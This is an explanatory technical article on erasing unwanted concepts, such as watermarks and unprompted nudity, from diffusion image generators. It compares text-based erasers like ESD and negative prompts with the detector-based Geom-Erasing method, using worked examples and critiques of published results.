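# Erasing unnamed and unprompted concepts from image generators

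## What is a concept without a prompt name?

Concept erasure techniques change an image generator so that it stops producing one kind of content, such as nudity or a living painter's style, while keeping its other abilities. Much of the research has centered on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose developers published its weights. The first version came with a safety filter, which anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers trained again on data without explicit images, but the model still produced some nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through both versions and counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Erasure instead edits the weights of the finished model.

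Most erasers start from a word the user supplies, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", and use the model's response to that word to define what to remove. This works badly when the unwanted thing has no word, or when the word has little effect on whether it appears, because of how words enter a diffusion model.

### How a caption enters the model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An encoder first compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder can rebuild the image from it. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 × 512 colour picture becomes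 a 64 × 64 latent with four channels. This reduces the picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

Each training step takes an image with its caption, encodes the image, picks a random time step t and mixes random noise ε into the latent. A larger t means more noise. The denoising network, a U-Net, receives the noisy latent zₜ, the time step and the caption c, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, captions, noise and time steps:

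L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampler removes part of it, and these two steps repeat, often 50 times. The decoder then turns the clean latent into an image.

The caption reaches the U-Net through two components. A text encoder (in Stable Diffusion 1, the text half of CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match images with captions) turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Cross-attention layers then feed those vectors into the picture. Each position in the latent supplies a query Q, each token supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes

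Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the keys. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. A position that matches the token "dog" strongly therefore takes in much of that token's value. The weights for one token across all positions form its attention map, a rough picture of where the word acts.

Other layers in the U-Net do not receive the text. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Self-attention, in which positions in the image exchange information, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the word was in the prompt. A model can therefore carry a visual concept in layers that no prompt directly affects.

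Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 joins text and image tokens into one sequence before attention, and flow-matching models predict a velocity, roughly the direction from noise towards image, whereas older models predict noise (Guo and Du, 2025, *VSF*). The arithmetic below still applies with velocity in place of noise.

### Guidance and negative prompts

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to trade variety for image quality, and nearly every text-based eraser borrows from it. During training, the procedure replaces some captions with an empty one (10% of them in later versions of Stable Diffusion 1). The same network thereby learns a conditional prediction, which uses the caption, and an unconditional one, which does not. At generation time the sampler computes both and exaggerates the difference:

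guided = unconditional + α × (conditional − unconditional)

Suppose that, for one of the thousands of entries in a real prediction, the unconditional value is 0.2 and the conditional value is 0.5. The prompt has contributed the difference, 0.3. With α = 7.5, a common setting, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

A negative prompt replaces the empty caption. If "glasses" yields 0.6 and the user's prompt yields 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15, and the sampler moves away from whatever "glasses" stands for.

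The method depends on the model matching the negative word to its target in time. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. The map for "glasses" settled on the face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. Removal succeeded when the negative prediction lined up with the forming object and cancelled it, and failed when the object was already nearly complete. A negative prompt applied only in the earliest steps could even produce glasses on a face that would otherwise have had none.

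Ordinary negative prompts don't work in some fast generators. Developers distil these models to work in one to eight steps, and the models normally run without the guidance that such prompts depend on. When Guo and Du applied guidance to a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, with "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the colours became badly oversaturated.

### How an eraser uses a word

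Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, writes the effect of a negative prompt into the weights. Its goal is a new distribution over images x:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

An image becomes less likely the more strongly the old model associates it with the concept c, and η sets the strength. Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into a ratio of terms that the model can already estimate, the probability of the image with the prompt and without it. Taking gradients of the logarithms then gives a target for the noise prediction:

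target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

With the numbers from before and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Training should change the word's effect on the prediction from +0.3 to −0.3. With η = 3, the target would be −0.7.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy produces a partly denoised latent from the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy makes two predictions on that latent, one with the word and one without, and the formula combines them into a target. Training then adjusts the trainable copy until its prediction for "nudity" matches the target. This takes 1,000 updates and requires no collected images.

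A user also chooses which layers to change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that contain the concept's name, which suits erasing a named artist. ESD-u changes the other layers, which suits erasing nudity, because nudity must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. At strength η = 1, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

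ESD dates from 2023 but is still in use. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) includes it as a baseline, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, which applies an adapted ESD loss to the velocity predictions of Flux, a newer generator.

ESD's only description of a concept is the difference between the model's conditional and unconditional predictions. Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0.2. If conditioning on the word leaves it at 0.2, the target is also 0.2, and training reproduces the old unconditional prediction, including any unwanted content. If the word moves the prediction towards a different concept, training removes that concept instead.

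### Terms for data and measurement

A forget set contains images, or image-caption pairs, that show what the model should stop producing. A retain set contains images or prompts used to keep the model's other abilities unchanged. Text-based work often defines both sets through language. For example, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), the set to erase for "car" consists of prompts such as "red car" and "small wooden car". The sets can't be defined this way when there is no word for the concept.

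A detector is a separate model used to check whether a concept appears in an image, and sometimes where. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses one in the usual way, generating 100 images of the erased concept and reporting the share in which the detector still finds it. The equivalent measure for unprompted content is the implicit concept ratio (ICR), the percentage of generated images that contain it.

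The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed, measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of reference images. It passes both sets through an image classifier called Inception, summarises each set of features by a mean m and a covariance C, and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

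The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. A higher score means a closer match. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) introduced the original version, which sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5 for readability.

Neither FID nor the CLIP score measures whether the concept is gone. Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.50 for Stable Diffusion and 13.68 after erasing nudity, and suggest that the improvement may come from the reference photographs, which contain no nudity. The CLIP score can also fail to reflect damage to concepts close to the erased one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore tests related concepts separately, for instance by checking whether a model can still draw a camera after "gun" is erased.

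### A word exists, but the thing appears unasked

Papers on unnamed concepts often fail to distinguish three situations that need different remedies. Watermarks are an example of one. They have a name, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds them to pictures of furniture and portraits whose prompts don't mention them. In *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) call these implicit concepts, meaning ones the model generates although the prompt doesn't specify them.

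More surprisingly, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between asking for a watermark and getting one (−0.08 over 1,000 samples, p = 0.21). This result covers only one keyword in one old model, and a phrase like "stock photo" might have had a stronger effect. But when a keyword doesn't affect whether the concept appears, ESD has nothing useful to subtract.

The erasers that fail here are those that rely on the concept's name. On test prompts from the Implicit Concept Dataset, which the same researchers built, 11.13% of Stable Diffusion's images contained a watermark. The figure was 11.28% after ESD and still 11.13% with a negative prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion, a more elaborate form of negative guidance, lowered it to 9.92%.

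### No word picks the thing out

A private person's face poses a different problem because the training data may not pair it with a name. The prompt "Elon Musk" produces a particular face because many captions in the data paired the name with it. A user can also type the name of someone whose photographs were never captioned with it, since the tokenizer will split any string into tokens, but those tokens may not produce the person's face. A visual feature that nobody has labelled, such as a recurring texture or defect, also has no name that the model could have learned to associate with it.

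*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists three obstacles to naming a concept in a prompt: the concept lies outside the model's vocabulary, the model has no vocabulary, or the description is unclear. As an example of models with no vocabulary, Rombach and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on collections of face photographs, and these produce faces from noise without a prompt.

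An eraser whose only input is a word cannot target a concept that has no name. ESD, for example, would have nothing to use as c. For missing or unclear names, Zhang and colleagues add an optional step, textual inversion, which learns a new word embedding from a few images. Their eraser then fine-tunes the U-Net to shrink that word's attention maps.

The method therefore needs cross-attention, as they acknowledge in their comparison of methods. This requirement is slightly at odds with their mention of models that have no vocabulary. A generator without words can still have cross-attention if it takes, for example, a layout of boxes as input. But a face generator that takes no input has neither words nor cross-attention, so removing one person from it requires a different method.

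### A word covers only part of the thing

Naming the concept helps remove nudity, up to a point. Liu and colleagues class both unsafe images and watermarks as implicit concepts, which is correct by their definition because both appear unrequested. In their tests, ESD did not change the watermark rate, but it cut the share of inappropriate images on a standard set of risky prompts from 39% to 19%. Negative prompts cut it to 16%. Naming the concept is evidently more effective for unsafe content than for watermarks, but the problem is that at least 16% of the images were still inappropriate.

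Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined that remainder in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* and found that "rhodesian" and "birth", neither close in meaning to nudity, could trigger exposed bodies. When they gave ESD a longer list of words to erase, the benefit soon levelled off while the FID got worse, so the extra words were damaging ordinary pictures without closing the gap.

They also used CLIP similarity to compare images in which nudity had survived erasure with the word "nudity" and with pictures the original model had generated for "a photo of nudity". The images were much closer to the pictures than to the word. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because CLIP tends to place any two images nearer to each other than an image and a text. The experiment with longer word lists does not have that weakness.

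Erasers that act only on the parts of the model where the prompt's words take effect, such as ESD-x, are the most likely to miss a concept the prompt doesn't name. ESD-u acts more widely in the model but still uses a single word to define its target. An evaluation can miss this weakness if it tests only prompts that name the concept. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) tests nudity with explicit prompts such as "naked figure" and with prompts that never name nudity but may still lead to it.

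The mismatch also occurs with concepts other than sexual content. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase "church", the model sometimes dropped the crosses and kept the building. A classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images, down from 73.8% before erasure. For "French horn", the same procedure reduced the figure from 99.6% to 0.4%.

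## Why do models draw things nobody asked for, and why do text-based erasers miss them?

Liu and colleagues give rates for Stable Diffusion of 11% for watermarks and 39% for inappropriate images. The watermark rate comes from prompts that are captions of ordinary web pictures, and the other comes from a set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). Both rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts, so neither is the rate an average user would see.

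### The two prompt sets

The watermark prompts come from Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned web images. The captions never include the word "watermark", and the test images paired with them have no watermarks. One prompt in the paper describes a man throwing a fishing net in a South African nature reserve, but the model added a watermark.

The 11% figure comes from a watermark classifier from LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. Some of the flagged images may be false alarms, because the classifier still flagged 7.13% of the output when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on watermark-free pictures only. But the copy may instead have kept some of what the original had learned about watermarks.

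Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built the I2P prompt set from Lexica, a website that stores generated images with their prompts. They searched for 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Lexica's search compares keywords with images, so a prompt could enter the set because of its image, whatever its wording. An automatic toxicity score flagged only 1.5% of the prompts. Some of the unflagged prompts still hint fairly openly at inappropriate content, while others don't mention it at all.

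Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, or Q16, which covers a wider range of content. The share of inappropriate images ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Q16 also flags harmless pictures, and they estimate the false alarm rate at roughly 9%.

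Other teams got quite different rates from the same prompts. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 24.42%, measured with Q16. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), a comparison of 26 generators, reports rates above 10% for several Stable Diffusion variants and below 1% for three other models.

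### Are newer generators better?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the watermark count on a current generator. The closest evidence comes from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London ruled on the case in November 2025, and The National Archives published the judgment. Getty, a stock-photo agency, had complained that generated images carried its own watermark or that of its iStock brand.

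Stability took 1,000 random prompts from real users and made 4,000 images with each of four versions of the model (1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6). None had such a watermark. Zero out of 1,000 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, and the experts on both sides thought the test probably underestimated the rate because the prompt collection leans towards art. The trial also concerned only two brands' marks, whereas LAION's classifier is meant to detect any watermark. Those differences may explain why version 1.4 scored zero here when its close relative, 1.5, scored 11% on web captions.

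Getty wrote prompts meant to produce watermarks. Stable Diffusion versions 1.2 to 2.1 produced them, but 2,600 attempts with XL and 1.6 produced none, and further experiments produced only four images with watermarks. The judge concluded that Stability had largely fixed the problem in XL and 1.6 by filtering the training data. Those two versions date from 2023, so even this evidence doesn't cover current models.

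### Pictures that show it, captions that omit it

Liu and colleagues suggest that models pick up implicit concepts from training images that show a concept their captions don't mention. For example, the caption for a stock photo of a sofa usually describes the sofa but not the watermark.

Training teaches the network which pictures tend to go with which captions. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "white sofa" carry a watermark, the network learns to add one to roughly a tenth of its white sofas. Let m stand for a visible mark and c for a caption. If captions never mention marks, and marks are equally common for every subject, then

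P(m | c) = P(m)

for every caption in the training data, and for the empty caption too. Nothing in training connects the word "watermark" with the mark. The conditional and unconditional predictions therefore treat marks alike, which leaves ESD and negative prompts nothing to subtract.

Watermarks are more common for some subjects than others. A message to Stability in September 2022 warned that prompts with the phrase "vector art" very often produced repeated iStock watermarks, and Getty obtained its own watermark by using "news photo" in a prompt. Both phrases make a watermark more likely without naming it. An eraser could target "vector art", but it would probably damage vector art as well as remove the watermarks.

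Several findings suggest that unrequested content comes from the training images. The experts in the Getty judgment agreed that the likelihood of a watermark depends on the prompt and on how often the watermark occurs in the training data. They added that the model probably has to be trained on many different pictures with the mark, because it would memorise the whole picture if it were trained on many copies of the same one. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* reports that GigaGAN, whose developers removed watermarked images from its training data, almost never produces watermarks. But GigaGAN also has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

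It is hard to filter training data completely. From version 1.2, Stable Diffusion's developers excluded images with an estimated watermark probability above 50%, but watermarks still appeared. While developing XL, Stability's staff complained that test versions added random furniture as well as watermarks, and one of them linked the furniture to a "watermark killer", apparently a filter.

The captions' role is harder to establish. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, with captions that never described the toy. The model then drew the toy for prompts that didn't mention it, such as "a cozy campfire scene". So a repeated object can appear without a trigger word, including in a newer model than the one Liu and colleagues used. A matching run with captions that did mention the toy would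 have shown how much the omission matters.

### The Implicit Concept Dataset

Liu and colleagues built the Implicit Concept Dataset (ICD) to reproduce the problem under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each of its three parts without attempting erasure.

| Part | Training images | Share containing the concept | Share of generated images containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR codes | 833 | 25% | 74.59% |
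| Watermarks | 160,000 | 50% | 30.40% |
| Text | 1,000,000 | 100% | 71.84% |

The first part used cartoon pictures of Pokémon with real QR codes pasted onto them. The watermark pictures come from Conceptual 12M, and the pictures with text come from LAION's data. The figures in the last column come from a separate detector for each concept.

Watermarks and text appeared less often in the output than in the training data. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had only partly adapted the model to the new data. The share of watermarked output kept rising during training. It also rose with the share of watermarked training images, from 7.13% when none had watermarks to 30.40% when half did. The FID usually fell during training, so a user who tracked only that score would have thought the model was improving.

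QR codes, by contrast, appeared three times as often as in the training data. Liu and colleagues give no reason in their supplement, but the dataset they describe there suggests memorisation. It has 802 pictures, not 833, and 80% were used for training, or about 640 pictures, some 160 of them with a code. The model probably saw each picture many times, and long training on a small set encourages memorisation. The cartoons differ from one another while QR codes all look much alike, so the code was the most repeated pattern in the set. It was also large, with sides a quarter to half as long as the picture's. False detections may also have raised the figure. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because even with only one image for each of the roughly 160 test captions, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

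These experiments vary how many pictures contain the concept, but the theory is also about captions. The best evidence on captions comes from a step in Liu and colleagues' erasure method. Adding the concept's name to the captions of watermarked pictures lowered the rate from 30.40% to 17.04%. With clean pictures the rate was 7.13%, so naming the watermark removed a little over half of the excess, which suggests that its omission from the captions is only part of the cause.

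### Two tests of the word "watermark"

Liu and colleagues ran two tests to find out why text-based erasers fail on watermarks. In the first, they found almost no correlation between asking for a watermark and getting one.

The reported correlation between asking for a watermark and getting one, r = −0.08 with p = 0.21 over 1,000 samples, is inconsistent. With that many samples, r = −0.08 gives a p-value of about 0.01, which most researchers would call significant. A p-value of 0.21 would fit about 250 samples, or a correlation of about −0.04. The conclusion holds either way because the effect is tiny. At r = −0.08, r² is 0.0064, so the word accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and the negative correlation means watermarks were slightly less likely when the prompt asked for one.

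The test shows that, in this model, the word doesn't reliably produce the pairs of images with and without a watermark that some erasers need for training. Other text can still affect watermarks, as "vector art" demonstrates. Users also had mixed results with negative prompts. In online discussions quoted in the Getty judgment, one person wrote that adding "watermark" or "text" to the negative prompt usually solved the problem, but another still got "awful lots of watermarks" after trying it.

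The result may not hold for newer generators. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) describes a test in which six models had to put watermarks in specified places. None did so correctly every time, but human raters gave FLUX.1, a recent model, a score of 9.17, apparently out of ten, so the word "watermark" clearly has some effect in that model. It may still not work for removal, since a model can learn to draw a watermark on request and still add others unasked.

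In the second test, Liu and colleagues compared the last layer's attention map for "watermark" with the generated image. The map wasn't concentrated on the watermark in plain Stable Diffusion, or with negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion or Forget-Me-Not. This would explain why Forget-Me-Not has so little effect, because shrinking a map that is concentrated elsewhere doesn't remove the watermark.

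This is weaker evidence than the correlation. It consists of example pictures, not a count over many images, and it covers a single layer, so the word could still affect the watermark in another. The map also shows only where the word has influence, and the layers that don't receive text may produce the watermark on their own.

### How the erasers scored

Liu and colleagues tried four text-based methods on the original model and on the three fine-tuned ones. The table gives the percentage of images that still contained the unwanted content.

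| Method | Watermarks, original model | QR codes, fine-tuned | Watermarks, fine-tuned | Text, fine-tuned | Inappropriate content, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.13 | 74.59 | 30.40 | 71.84 | 39 |
| ESD | 11.28 | 17.64 | 28.98 | 38.08 | 19 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10.83 | 80.42 | 30.76 | 74.75 | not tested |
| Negative prompt | 11.13 | 59.64 | 27.71 | 65.63 | 16 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9.92 | 70.25 | 32.56 | 66.08 | 13 |

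No method removed many of the watermarks. Safe Latent Diffusion did best on the original model, where it removed about a ninth of them, but on the fine-tuned model it slightly increased their number.

Safe Latent Diffusion uses three predictions at each step: one without text, one for the user's prompt and one for a description of the unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues combine them as

guided = unconditional + α × (prompt − unconditional − γ)

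γ = μ × (unwanted − unconditional)

The weight μ is zero wherever the prompt isn't leading towards the unwanted content, which spares the rest of the picture. Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0.2, the prompt gives 0.5 and the unwanted phrase gives 0.6. With μ = 1 and α = 7.5, γ is 0.4 and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, a strong push away from the unwanted content. If the unwanted phrase leaves the prediction at 0.2, γ is zero and the method does nothing. The method is more selective than a negative prompt, but it also depends on the model responding to the unwanted phrase.

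ESD is an apparent exception because it cut the share of images with QR codes from 74.59% to 17.64%, but it also worsened FID from 65.82 to 90.97. Liu and colleagues argue that ESD pushes the model away from whatever it used to generate, whether or not the concept is present. Since about three quarters of those images contained a QR code, this removed most of the codes along with much of the cartoon content.

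That explanation may be incomplete. People mention QR codes and lettering in captions more than they mention watermarks, so the original training may have given those words some meaning. Negative prompts also reduced QR codes and text a little, which fits this idea. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them. Either way, ESD can remove an implicit concept when it dominates the output and the user will accept damage to everything else.

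### Why words work better on nudity and violence

The same tools cut the rate of inappropriate images on I2P by half or more. With a false alarm rate of about 9%, some of the images still flagged were probably harmless, so the 13% reported for Safe Latent Diffusion probably overstates its true rate.

The captions probably explain this difference too. People who post explicit pictures tend to describe them, and even neutral words can become linked with nudity. Schramowski and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. The model reproduced this bias. When they prompted it with each country's name followed by "body", 35% of the images showed nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. The words in a prompt can therefore make nudity more or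 less likely even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on similar prompts for 50 countries. By their count, the unmodified model produced nude images 74.18% of the time, and the negative prompt "nudity" lowered that to 20.44%. ESD-x lowered it to 14.32%, but ESD-u, the version Gandikota and colleagues recommended for nudity, lowered it only to 43.30%. The text of these prompts itself causes the nudity, which may be why ESD-x, which changes the layers that read the text, worked better.

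Kim and colleagues' own eraser trains the model to treat "nudity" as an empty prompt, and it reduced the rate to 1.68%. This works if an empty prompt rarely produces the unwanted content. An empty prompt would be a poor target for erasing watermarks, because the model adds them unprompted.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, negative prompts cut sexual content from 30% to 8% of images and violence less sharply, from 40% to 19%. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate content from the training data, because their method needs a model that has already learned what such content looks like. For watermarks, the trial evidence instead favours filtering the training data, which worked where text-based methods had not.

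### Unprompted nudity in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use "implicit concept" more narrowly. *SPEED* (2025) and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) both test implicit concept erasure on I2P, with nudity as the target. A good score on that test is weak evidence that a method can erase watermarks, because nudity is the case where text already helps with erasure.

The best results on Stable Diffusion are now very good. The eraser in *UnHype* (2026) uses a second network to generate changes to the model's weights. NudeNet made only eight detections in the edited model's images over all 4,703 I2P prompts. Raw counts from different papers can't be compared directly, because not every paper uses the full set. The nudity test in *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, has only 142 prompts.

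According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, some erasers that retrain the model work well even against adversarial prompts but considerably reduce the quality of unrelated images. Methods that edit the weights directly are faster but less reliable.

The results on a newer architecture are much worse. In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) tested several erasers on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model. They first added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes the model produce explicit images. On I2P, NudeNet found nudity in 56.3% of the images before erasure and 59.4% after ESD. The rate was 54.9% after EraseAnything, which was designed for this type of model, and 53.8% after Unified Concept Editing, which changes the attention weights directly. Their own method, which adjusts attention while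 the image forms, lowered the rate to 39.6%.

The adapter makes this an unusually hard test, because the erasers had to counteract weights trained for the opposite purpose. The 56.3% rate therefore applies to FLUX.1-dev with the adapter, not to the model alone, and the erasers might do better without it. The results also depend heavily on the detector. When Azam and colleagues had a vision-language model judge the images instead of NudeNet, it rated only 8.1% of them unsafe before erasure and 9.8% after ESD.

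## Can a detector teach the model a word for the concept?

Erasing methods can do little with the word "watermark" because Stable Diffusion never learned to connect it with actual watermarks. Liu and colleagues designed Geom-Erasing to teach the model that connection. The method uses a detector to find the concept in a set of images, then expands their captions with the concept's name and new tokens that give its position. Once the model has learned these words, a user can put them in a negative prompt.

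The method assumes that implicit concepts take up only part of a picture. A watermark might be a line of lettering across the middle, and in many unsafe images the problem is limited to areas of exposed skin.

### From a box to words

The detector returns a confidence p that the concept is present, along with the coordinates of a box around it. With a threshold τ, Geom-Erasing turns the caption c into a new caption c′:

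c′ = c, if p < τ

c′ = c + name + location tokens, otherwise

The method makes the location tokens by laying a grid over the picture and adding one token per cell to the text encoder's vocabulary. The caption then gets the token for every cell the box touches.

Take a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, the size Liu and colleagues use for watermarks, and a grid of 32 × 32 cells. Each cell is 8 pixels wide. Suppose the detector finds a watermark in a box that runs from (58, 202) at the upper left to (196, 230) at the lower right. The method divides by 8 and rounds outwards:

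- left edge: 58 / 8 = 7.25, rounded down to 7
- top edge: 202 / 8 = 25.25, rounded down to 25
- right edge: 196 / 8 = 24.5, rounded up to 25
- bottom edge: 230 / 8 = 28.75, rounded up to 29

The box touches 25 − 7 = 18 columns and 29 − 25 = 4 rows, or 72 of the 1,024 cells. The caption "white sofa" becomes "white sofa watermark" followed by 72 tokens, running from the token for column 8, row 26 to the token for column 25, row 29. (The paper's caption formula would include one more column and one more row, but the cell count in its loss function gives 72.) The latent for a picture of this size is also 32 × 32, so each cell matches one position in the latent.

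CLIP's text encoder normally reads at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, so 72 location tokens leave only three for the caption itself. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they got around this limit.

The tokens come from *GeoDiffusion* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023), earlier work by an overlapping group. Chen and colleagues were generating street scenes to train object detectors and needed each car or pedestrian to appear in a specified box. They described a box with only two tokens, one for its upper-left corner and one for its lower-right corner. An object detector reached a mean average precision of 31.8 on their 512 × 512 pictures, compared with 48.2 on real photographs, so Stable Diffusion can learn a good deal about what such tokens mean. But they fine-tuned the whole text encoder and U-Net to achieve this.

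LAION's watermark classifier only detects whether a picture has a watermark, so Liu and colleagues had no box to start from. Instead, they used the classifier's activation map, which shows the areas that contributed most to its decision, and kept the 72 highest-ranked grid cells.

### Two ways to use the new captions

Liu and colleagues apply the method in two settings. In data removal, someone wants to fine-tune a generator on a dataset that contains, say, watermarks, without the model picking them up. In model removal, the generator already draws watermarks and the aim is to stop it. (The version presented at ECCV, a computer vision conference, calls these data refinement and model refinement.)

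Data removal trains the model's weights as well as the new tokens. The new captions separate the pictures with marks from those without. If the detector makes no mistakes, then

P(m | caption with name and location tokens) = 1

P(m | ordinary caption) = 0

where m again stands for a visible mark. The user can then write an ordinary prompt and expect a clean picture. Guidance may help as well, by pushing the picture away from an unconditional prediction that still includes marks.

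To stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing watermarks, Liu and colleagues gathered 5,000 prompts that lead it to produce them and used the classifier to label where the marks were. They then trained only the added tokens, one group for the concept's presence and one for its location. The tokens have no effect unless they are used, so they have to go in the negative prompt each time someone generates an image.

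Nobody knows in advance where a mark would appear in a new picture, so the negative prompt contains location tokens from all over the grid, picked at even intervals or at random.

### Results on contaminated datasets

Geom-Erasing worked far better than any of the text-based methods in data removal. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the three parts of the Implicit Concept Dataset.

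| Concept | ICR, ordinary fine-tuning | ICR, Geom-Erasing | FID, ordinary fine-tuning | FID, Geom-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR codes | 74.59% | 5.38% | 65.82 | 41.41 |
| Watermarks | 30.40% | 5.02% | 7.59 | 6.99 |
| Text | 71.84% | 13.48% | 54.23 | 38.74 |

The image quality scores also improved, whereas ESD had reduced QR codes but made FID much worse. Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, because the reference pictures contain none of the three concepts.

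The three ICR figures probably don't come from the same procedure. An earlier version of the paper, *Geom-Erasing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives the same results for QR codes and text but 7.23% for watermarks. In that version, images were generated from ordinary prompts only. The later watermark figure of 5.02% comes from adding the name and evenly spaced location tokens as a negative prompt. Since the other two figures didn't change, they were most likely measured without a negative prompt.

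Text was the hardest case, perhaps because every training picture contained it. Every caption therefore received the word "text" and some location tokens, so the dataset had no clean pictures with ordinary captions. The model could learn what such a picture looks like only from its earlier training and from the parts of each image that the tokens didn't mark. It still got down to 13.48%, which is rather impressive.

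Liu and colleagues used the same detector to label the training images and to grade the output, which weakens their measurements. Any kind of mark the detector tends to miss would go unlabelled in training and uncounted in the test.

### Which part does the work?

Liu and colleagues tested the components separately on the watermark dataset, without a negative prompt.

| What they added to ordinary fine-tuning | ICR | FID |
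|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.40% | 7.59 |
| Loss weights only | 29.38% | 6.46 |
| Name only | 17.04% | 7.06 |
| Location tokens only | 11.18% | 6.97 |
| Name and location tokens | 7.36% | 6.81 |
| Name, location tokens and loss weights | 7.23% | 6.42 |
| Nothing, but trained on clean images only | 7.13% | 6.93 |

With the clean-image rate as the target, the name alone removes only a little over half of the excess watermarks. The location tokens alone remove 83%, and the two together remove 99%.

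Location tokens alone work better than the name alone. The tokens appear only in the captions of watermarked pictures, so they indicate that a watermark is present as well as where it is. The model may even learn more easily from them than from "watermark", because they are new and it has no older associations to unlearn.

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the positions or whether 72 meaningless new tokens would have worked just as well. The closest they came was a test of inaccurate boxes. They shifted the selected cells by random amounts and measured how well the shifted cells matched the originals, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For the 18 × 4 block in the example, a shift of four columns and one row leaves 14 × 3 = 42 shared cells out of 102, an IoU of 0.41. Erasure held up until the IoU fell to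 about 0.4 and got worse below that. If the positions carried no information, shifting them further shouldn't have mattered, so they probably do contribute something.

This tolerance is useful because activation maps are imprecise, but the test covers only one kind of error. If a detector misses a watermark altogether, the marked picture keeps its ordinary caption, which teaches the model to associate ordinary captions with watermarks. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many such misses the method can tolerate.

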